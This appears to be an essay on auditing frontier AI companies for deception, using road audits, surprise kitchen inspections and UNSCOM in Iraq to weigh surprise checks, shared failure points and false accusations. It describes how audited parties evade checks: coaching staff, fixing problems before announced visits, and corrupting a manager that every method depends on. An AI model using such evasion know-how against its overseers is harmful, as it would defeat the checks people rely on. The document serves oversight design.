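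To measure how much money was missing, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated the amount of sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much material is lost without theft. The villages did not know about this survey until the surveyors arrived.

In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7 percent of the reported spending on the roads' main items was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected an audit. Estimates of the reduction ranged from about 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the method, and Olken settles on about 8. Villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for a visit, so the threat of an audit seems to have caused the improvement.

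The auditors did not check who had worked on the roads. In villages that expected an audit, the project leader's relatives became 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and village officials' relatives 8 points more likely. Of the households surveyed, 30 percent had such work. Olken considers this suggestive evidence that officials replaced one form of corruption with another, though they may simply have trusted their relatives to work well. An AI company that expects auditors to sample its training logs could similarly move a problem somewhere they rarely look, so auditors should make some of their random checks outside the usual areas.

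Almost a fifth of the money was still missing even though the audits were certain. Auditors found fault with 90 percent of the villages, but mostly for missing receipts and skipped procedures, which did not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare. The audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose. In those villages, Olken estimates that only about 6 percent of the money was missing. This fits the inspection game, in which frequent inspections fail if they rarely expose cheating or the penalty is small. The villages knew the auditors were coming, so the experiment measured the effect of certain audits, not surprise audits.

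### Does surprise make a difference?

Food inspectors in Maricopa County, Arizona, normally arrive without warning. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, the county began inspecting kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video call at prearranged times. Most other kitchens still received surprise visits. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) used this change to study the effect of advance notice.

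Inspectors can also see less on a video call, so Makofske looked separately at five rules that they check with a simple test in either format, such as taking the temperature of food. Video inspections found 53 percent fewer violations of these rules than expected from on-site visits. The difference disappeared when inspectors returned in person, which suggests that staff had fixed problems just before the call and then let them recur.

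Advance notice also seems to have made kitchens more careless. Compared with inspections before the change, video inspections found 41 percent fewer violations of all kinds, but the first surprise visits afterwards found 28 percent more.

Other comparisons found smaller effects. In Las Vegas, inspectors often visit several restaurants in one building on the same day, so only the first is taken by surprise. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (2021) reports that inspectors cited restaurants for 31 percent more critical violations when those restaurants were inspected first. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) reports that inspectors in Los Angeles found 16.3 percent more of the most serious violations when their visits were a surprise. A predictable schedule can have an effect similar to advance notice. Makofske cites a study by Zou, which found that pollution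 near American air monitors that run every sixth day was 1.6 percent lower on the days they ran.

Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. They found no difference in how well the two groups met the performance indicators. With only 23 hospitals, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. It also did not examine whether surprise inspections change a hospital's safety culture, as *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* points out. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* describes a hospital whose results improved before an inspection and dropped immediately afterwards, so some hospitals do prepare for inspectors.

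The results in the kitchens and the Danish hospitals may have differed because the inspectors checked different things. A cook can move food to a colder fridge in minutes, but a hospital can't retrain its nurses in a week. If so, surprise matters most for things that people can change quickly. At an AI company, these include safety filters, access permissions, the model an account connects to and the answers staff have agreed to give. Australia requires short-notice inspections of its hospitals, but the notice can be as long as 48 hours, which would give an AI company plenty of time to brief five employees.

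### Surprise at an AI company

Random requests for logs are the cheapest option. The auditor names a few runs or dates, and the company must deliver the records within hours. Read-only access to the log system would be better, because the auditor could draw a sample without telling anyone.

For an unscheduled interview, the auditor picks a name at random from the staff directory in the morning and speaks to that person the same day. The employee should still be able to bring a lawyer or postpone for a good reason, and the auditor can record how often people postpone. If random interviews are routine, managers can't assume that an employee who talks to the auditor has complained about something.

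Site visits are the most disruptive and the hardest to secure. An AI company's offices and data centres hold model weights worth stealing, and a thief could pose as an inspector. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information. The company could vet named inspectors in advance, provide on-site lockers for their equipment, and escort them, as long as the inspectors choose where to go. A short delay at the door is reasonable if staff are dealing with an emergency, but the auditor should record its length and reason.

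Frequent visits also take up staff time, and they may achieve little by themselves. Makofske cites a later experiment by Duflo and colleagues that doubled the frequency of environmental inspections at Indian factories. Inspectors reported more violations, but average emissions did not fall. An auditor with a limited budget may do better to make each inspection more thorough.

Embedded evaluators could avoid some of these problems. The six METR employees with office space at Anthropic do not need to arrange a visit, so a contract could let them sample logs and approach staff without notice.

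Brundage and colleagues recommend reviews after major events such as new releases. But the company sets its own release dates and can prepare for those reviews, so the auditor also needs random checks at other times.

Legal authority is a bigger obstacle than cost. Maricopa County's food inspectors can suspend a kitchen's permit, but a voluntary AI auditor can enter only with the company's consent. The company could agree in the audit contract to a minimum inspection rate, a maximum notice period and the auditor's right to publish any refusal. If the company rents its data centres, their owner would have to agree too. Even then, the company could turn an inspector away and accept the bad publicity, unless a law gave the inspector a right to enter.

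It is unclear whether any AI auditor has made an unannounced visit or held unscheduled interviews. The investigators at OpenAI traced a random sample of messages from the agents' message board, but OpenAI had supplied the records they sampled from and invited them to each visit. Brundage and colleagues include short-notice inspections at AAL-4, which is not yet feasible. Random log requests and same-day interviews do not depend on the unproven hardware at that level, so a company and its auditor could agree to them now.

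## Combining methods so that one deception cannot defeat them all

Before combining methods, an auditor should ask what a company would have to control to deceive all of them at once. The auditor can list every person, system and organization that each method relies on, and look for any that appear under more than one method. For example, random log requests and same-day interviews can both fail if they rely on the same compliance manager.

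### How often four methods fail together

Suppose an auditor uses four methods, and each misses a concealment half the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is:

0.5^4 = 6.25%

Now suppose that all four rely on the compliance manager, and that a company with something to hide has a 20 percent chance of getting her to help. If she helps, every method fails. If she refuses, the methods work as before:

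P(all miss) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5^4 = 25%

| Number of methods | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, if all rely on the manager |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 25% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 20.3% |

The last column cannot fall below 20 percent while every method relies on her, however many the auditor adds. Even a poor fifth method would help more if she could not influence it. If it missed 70 percent of concealments, the chance that all five miss would be 0.25 × 0.7 = 17.5 percent.

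These figures are invented, and an auditor would struggle to estimate real ones. People planning a deception will look for the manager everyone relies on, so the 20 percent is not a matter of luck.

A method helps an audit only if it could detect the secret in question. A power meter and a cloud bill might both help to expose a hidden training run, but neither would reveal a failed safety test that took a few seconds of computing. An auditor who combined them with two methods that each miss the test half the time would still miss it 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 25 percent of the time, even if all four methods were independent.

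### Iraq before and after the defector

United Nations inspectors in Iraq faced a government that coordinated its answers and controlled most of the evidence. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check that it did. Iraq maintained that its biological work had been basic research by ten people.

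UNSCOM's best evidence against this account concerned growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. The United Nations (1995) reported in April that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes of it in 1988, supposedly for hospitals. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the shipment would have lasted about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five. It came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, although hospitals normally use packs of a kilogram or less, and it did not include the types they used most.

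Inspectors could find only 22 tonnes of the medium. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 to hospitals in regions where rioters later destroyed the medium and the paperwork. It produced documents to support this story, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

Other evidence came from suppliers. One confirmed that Iraq had tried to order anthrax strains, which Iraq denied. Another reported that Iraq had ordered a sophisticated air filtration system for laboratories at Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq said it had built to make animal feed. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a review in autumn 1994 had already strengthened UNSCOM's suspicion that Al Hakam made biological weapons agents. So before any senior insider came forward, the inspectors had good evidence of a weapons programme and a likely site, but they did not know how much agent Iraq had produced or whether it had loaded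 any into weapons.

Iraq's leaders were managing the issue from the top. Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995) summarizes a discussion that February about how UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, might interpret the biological file and how the UN might react. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) gives the order of events that summer:

- On 1 July, Iraq admitted that it had produced large quantities of two biological warfare agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons.
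- On 4 August, it repeated this denial in a written declaration.
- On 7 August, General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes for long periods, left Baghdad for Jordan.
- On 17 August, Iraq withdrew its declaration and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads.
- On 20 August, an Iraqi general directed the inspectors to a farm that he said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house, they found boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents, mostly about nuclear work.

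Kamel's defection led Iraq to make a much fuller admission before Ekeus interviewed him on 22 August. Iraq's leaders could not know what Kamel would reveal and presumably wanted to disclose it first. They also blamed him for the concealment.

According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, Kamel added that Iraq had hidden two missile launchers and computer disks with nuclear information, and he named people who knew where they were. He agreed that there had been 25 biological warheads, but only after Ekeus suggested the number, so his answer was weak confirmation. He also said that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons.

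The United Nations (1995) reported in December that the farm documents had sped up UNSCOM's work considerably. But they did not include the military industry's headquarters records, and inspectors thought many production and purchasing records were also missing. The Independent reported that the papers looked surprisingly clean for documents found on a chicken farm. Iraqi officials may have chosen what the inspectors found. The documents were strong evidence that Iraq's earlier denials were false, but they did little to show that it had nothing else to disclose.

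The inspectors had been overconfident where they had less contradictory evidence. In June, they believed they had a good overall picture of Iraq's past missile and chemical programmes, according to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*. They then learned that Iraq had made its own rocket engines and had a much larger VX nerve agent programme than it had admitted.

UNSCOM's inspectors may also have revealed too much of what they knew. After they reported the missing growth medium in April, Iraq's July draft contained new figures for how much medium it had used. Inspectors strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted the figures to explain the gap. An AI auditor should therefore get a company's full declaration before showing the company any contradictory evidence.

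Aerial photographs exposed a rehearsed story about Iraq's missile launchers. Iraq had told inspectors when and where it destroyed them, but UNSCOM (1998) found no sign of destruction in its photographs of those sites from that time. Iraq then changed the date. It had coached the staff whom UNSCOM interviewed for six years, until August 1997. More interviews with the same people might never have exposed the story, but Iraq could not alter UNSCOM's photographs.

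### What missing records did not prove

Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991, in breach of the Security Council's terms. It also lied about the destruction. To hide its production of engines, for example, it claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed 83. Inspectors could not tell how much of the missing material Iraq had destroyed and how much it had kept. The United Nations (1996) described the remaining amounts as relatively minor "but highly significant", and in January 1999 it still could not reconcile what Iraq had acquired for its biological programme with what the country had used or destroyed (United Nations, 1999).

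In February 2003, a month before the American-led invasion, chief inspector Hans Blix told the Security Council that an Iraqi document suggested about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. According to the United Nations, he warned against assuming that the agent existed but did not rule it out. UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reports that he repeated the warning that June.

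The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion, concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) that the country's weapons capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991". Its head, Charles Duelfer, judged that Iraq had kept no stocks but said he could not answer every question definitively, according to RFE/RL. Kamel had apparently told the truth on the main point in 1995. Iraq's earlier lies gave the inspectors good reason to distrust it, but not every later denial was false.

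Missing material had helped UNSCOM reach the right conclusion about the biological programme because other evidence supported it. The drums were too large, the growth medium was the wrong type, and suppliers contradicted Iraq's story. The case for hidden weapons in 2003 relied much more on the lack of proof that Iraq had destroyed them. Iraq could have lacked that proof whether it had kept the weapons or destroyed them without adequate records.

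An AI auditor who finds a fifth of a company's computing unexplained should look for evidence that would be unlikely if the innocent explanations were true. Scattered idle time would fit unreliable chips, but two months of steady heavy use on one group of chips would contradict the company's claim that they were broken. If the company has deleted the logs, the auditor should report that nobody can verify how it used the chips. To prevent this, the audit contract can require the company to keep its logs and let the auditor witness any deletion.

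### Two designs for an AI company

The designs of Baker and colleagues and of Brundage and colleagues both combine checks on people with checks on hardware.

Baker and colleagues want their six layers to answer four questions. Did the declared models and outputs come from the computing work the developer claims? Do they have the properties the rules require? Has the developer accounted for everything its known data centres did? Does it have any hidden data centres? In principle, a complete version of any layer could answer all four, so the other five would provide backup.

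Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on how loyal the staff are. The hardware layers also share dependencies. Inspectors would analyse data from both the network devices and the power sensors on "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure, so someone who corrupted those computers could defeat two layers at once. Devices fitted to declared chips also cannot monitor undeclared ones, so inspectors need an accurate list of chips.

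For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues want several independently selected audit teams that share no dependencies. Auditors would take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, offer bounties to people who report undeclared computing, and hire specialists to attack the verification system itself.

The teams could never be completely independent, because they would all examine the same company. They might also use the same cryptographic software and chips from the same manufacturer, and recruit from the same small group of experts. Separate teams are still useful, since it is harder to capture three organizations than one, but they could all miss a flaw in a tool they shared.

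| | Six layers | AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Checking rules between rival states on work that uses thousands of chips for months | Auditing a whole company that may be trying to deceive the auditor |
| Main shared dependencies | Trusted clusters, the list of chips, loyal accomplices | The company's cooperation, hardware makers, common software and cryptography |
| What could start soon | Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Short-notice interviews, random log requests and bounties |
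| What is not ready | Most of the hardware checks, which a determined state could probably evade until researchers make substantial progress | Tamper-evident records and hardware checks across a whole company |
| When the full design might be ready | After substantial research, manufacturing and testing | Possibly late 2027, if significant investment began soon after January 2026 |
| Cost | New devices and trusted clusters, and possibly replacing insecure chips | Several million dollars a year per company, by a very uncertain estimate |

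Reaching AAL-4 by late 2027 now looks optimistic. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by early to mid-2026, but METR's four-company pilot that spring met only part of that standard. Brundage and colleagues also mention an early test in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined used secure areas of Nvidia chips to protect both the model and the questions, but only on small systems not in public use. AVERI's 2026 trial with Google covered only one commercial model, while an AAL-4 audit would have to cover every important system in the company.

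The four assessors in OpenAI's November 2026 pilot all depend on OpenAI, which chose them and controls their access. The pilot may produce good work, but four clean reports from it would be much weaker evidence than four from teams that OpenAI had not chosen.

### The costs of checking for deception

Every person or device with deep access to an AI company gives thieves another possible way to steal its secrets. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that giving even a company's own auditors technical access makes their conclusions more reliable but increases the security risk. They suggest graded access, secure rooms and time limits. An internal team exposes fewer secrets to outsiders but is less independent.

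Splitting the work between auditors would limit what any one of them could leak. But if one reads the logs, another conducts the interviews and neither sees the other's notes, they could miss contradictions. To catch these, one or two senior auditors could read everything on the company's premises, under strict controls.

Several million dollars a year is a small expense for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, since even $5 million would be only 0.025 percent. Delays may cost more. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a company could replace a model before a six-month audit of it ends. They suggest checking models more often than governance, which changes slowly. A smaller developer might be unable to afford the highest level, which is a reason to reserve it for the companies that pose the greatest risks.

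False accusations are a more serious problem, because adding methods makes them more likely. Suppose an auditor examines 100 companies, 10 of which are hiding something. The auditor uses four independent methods. Each has a 50 percent chance of flagging a dishonest company and a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging an honest one. If one flag were enough for an accusation, the auditor would accuse about 9 of the 10 dishonest companies, but also about 17 of the 90 honest ones:

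90 × (1 − 0.95^4) ≈ 17

If the auditor required flags from two methods, the number of honest companies accused would fall to about one, but the auditor would catch only about 7 of the dishonest ones. A single flag should therefore lead to more checks before any accusation. The two flags also need to rest on separate evidence, because one faulty log could make two methods raise false alarms. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a formal chance to correct factual errors, which would catch some of these mistakes.

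Some companies would also become less candid if auditors treated them as suspects. Staff who expect every slip to count against them may answer narrowly and consult lawyers before they speak. Much of what auditors have learned about AI companies came through cooperation. For example, Anthropic revised parts of its sabotage report after METR asked a follow-up question. If METR had been hostile, Anthropic might only have defended the original wording.

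Iraq's behavior suggests that a dishonest organization responds differently. The United Nations found that Iraq disclosed new facts about its missiles mostly when it knew that UNSCOM had information from elsewhere. A friendlier approach would probably have produced little more. Since auditors cannot know in advance whether a company is honest, they can make the strictest checks routine for everyone. Employees have less reason to feel accused if the auditor picks them at random from a list. Auditors could also give companies a short period to correct a declaration without penalty before showing them any contradictory evidence.

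### What an auditor can do without legal powers

Most of the useful combinations need the company's consent but no new technology or law. The table separates measures that a contract can provide from those that only a government can require.

| Method | Available now, if the company agrees | Needs legal powers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent appointment | A neutral body chooses the auditor and pays from a pooled fund | Preventing the company from leaving the fund or rejecting the auditor |
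| Assurances and interviews | Precise signed statements, and private interviews with staff the auditor picks | Compelling people to answer, and fining companies for all false statements to private auditors |
| Insider reports | A reporting channel that managers cannot read, and a promise not to retaliate | Protection against retaliation that every worker can enforce |
| Outside records | Bills and confirmations sent directly by suppliers | Ordering suppliers to answer without the company's permission |
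| Model tests | Comparing the audited model with the one that customers or staff use | Requiring attestation for every model, including internal ones |
| Surprise inspection | Random log requests, same-day interviews and agreed notice periods | Entering premises after the company refuses |

Auditors can buy ordinary customer accounts without telling the company, but its terms of use may forbid some tests. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers and legislators to create "safe harbors" that protect auditors who test in good faith.

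A voluntary auditor with a small budget should choose methods with different weaknesses. To detect a hidden training run, the auditor could combine bills sent directly by cloud providers, logs whose hashes the company published in advance, private interviews with engineers, and an outside reporting channel. To defeat all four, the company would have to deceive or corrupt a supplier, falsify its logs before publishing the hashes, and silence every engineer who knew about the run. The auditor's report should state that a suppressed test result would be easier to hide, because it might leave no trace in the bills and the other three methods could all depend on the same small team.

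All the methods in the middle column also depend on the company's continued consent. Legal powers would remove that dependency but not guarantee quick results. UNSCOM had Security Council backing, cameras, aerial photographs and inspections without notice, and it still took four years to get Iraq to admit that it had filled weapons with biological agents.
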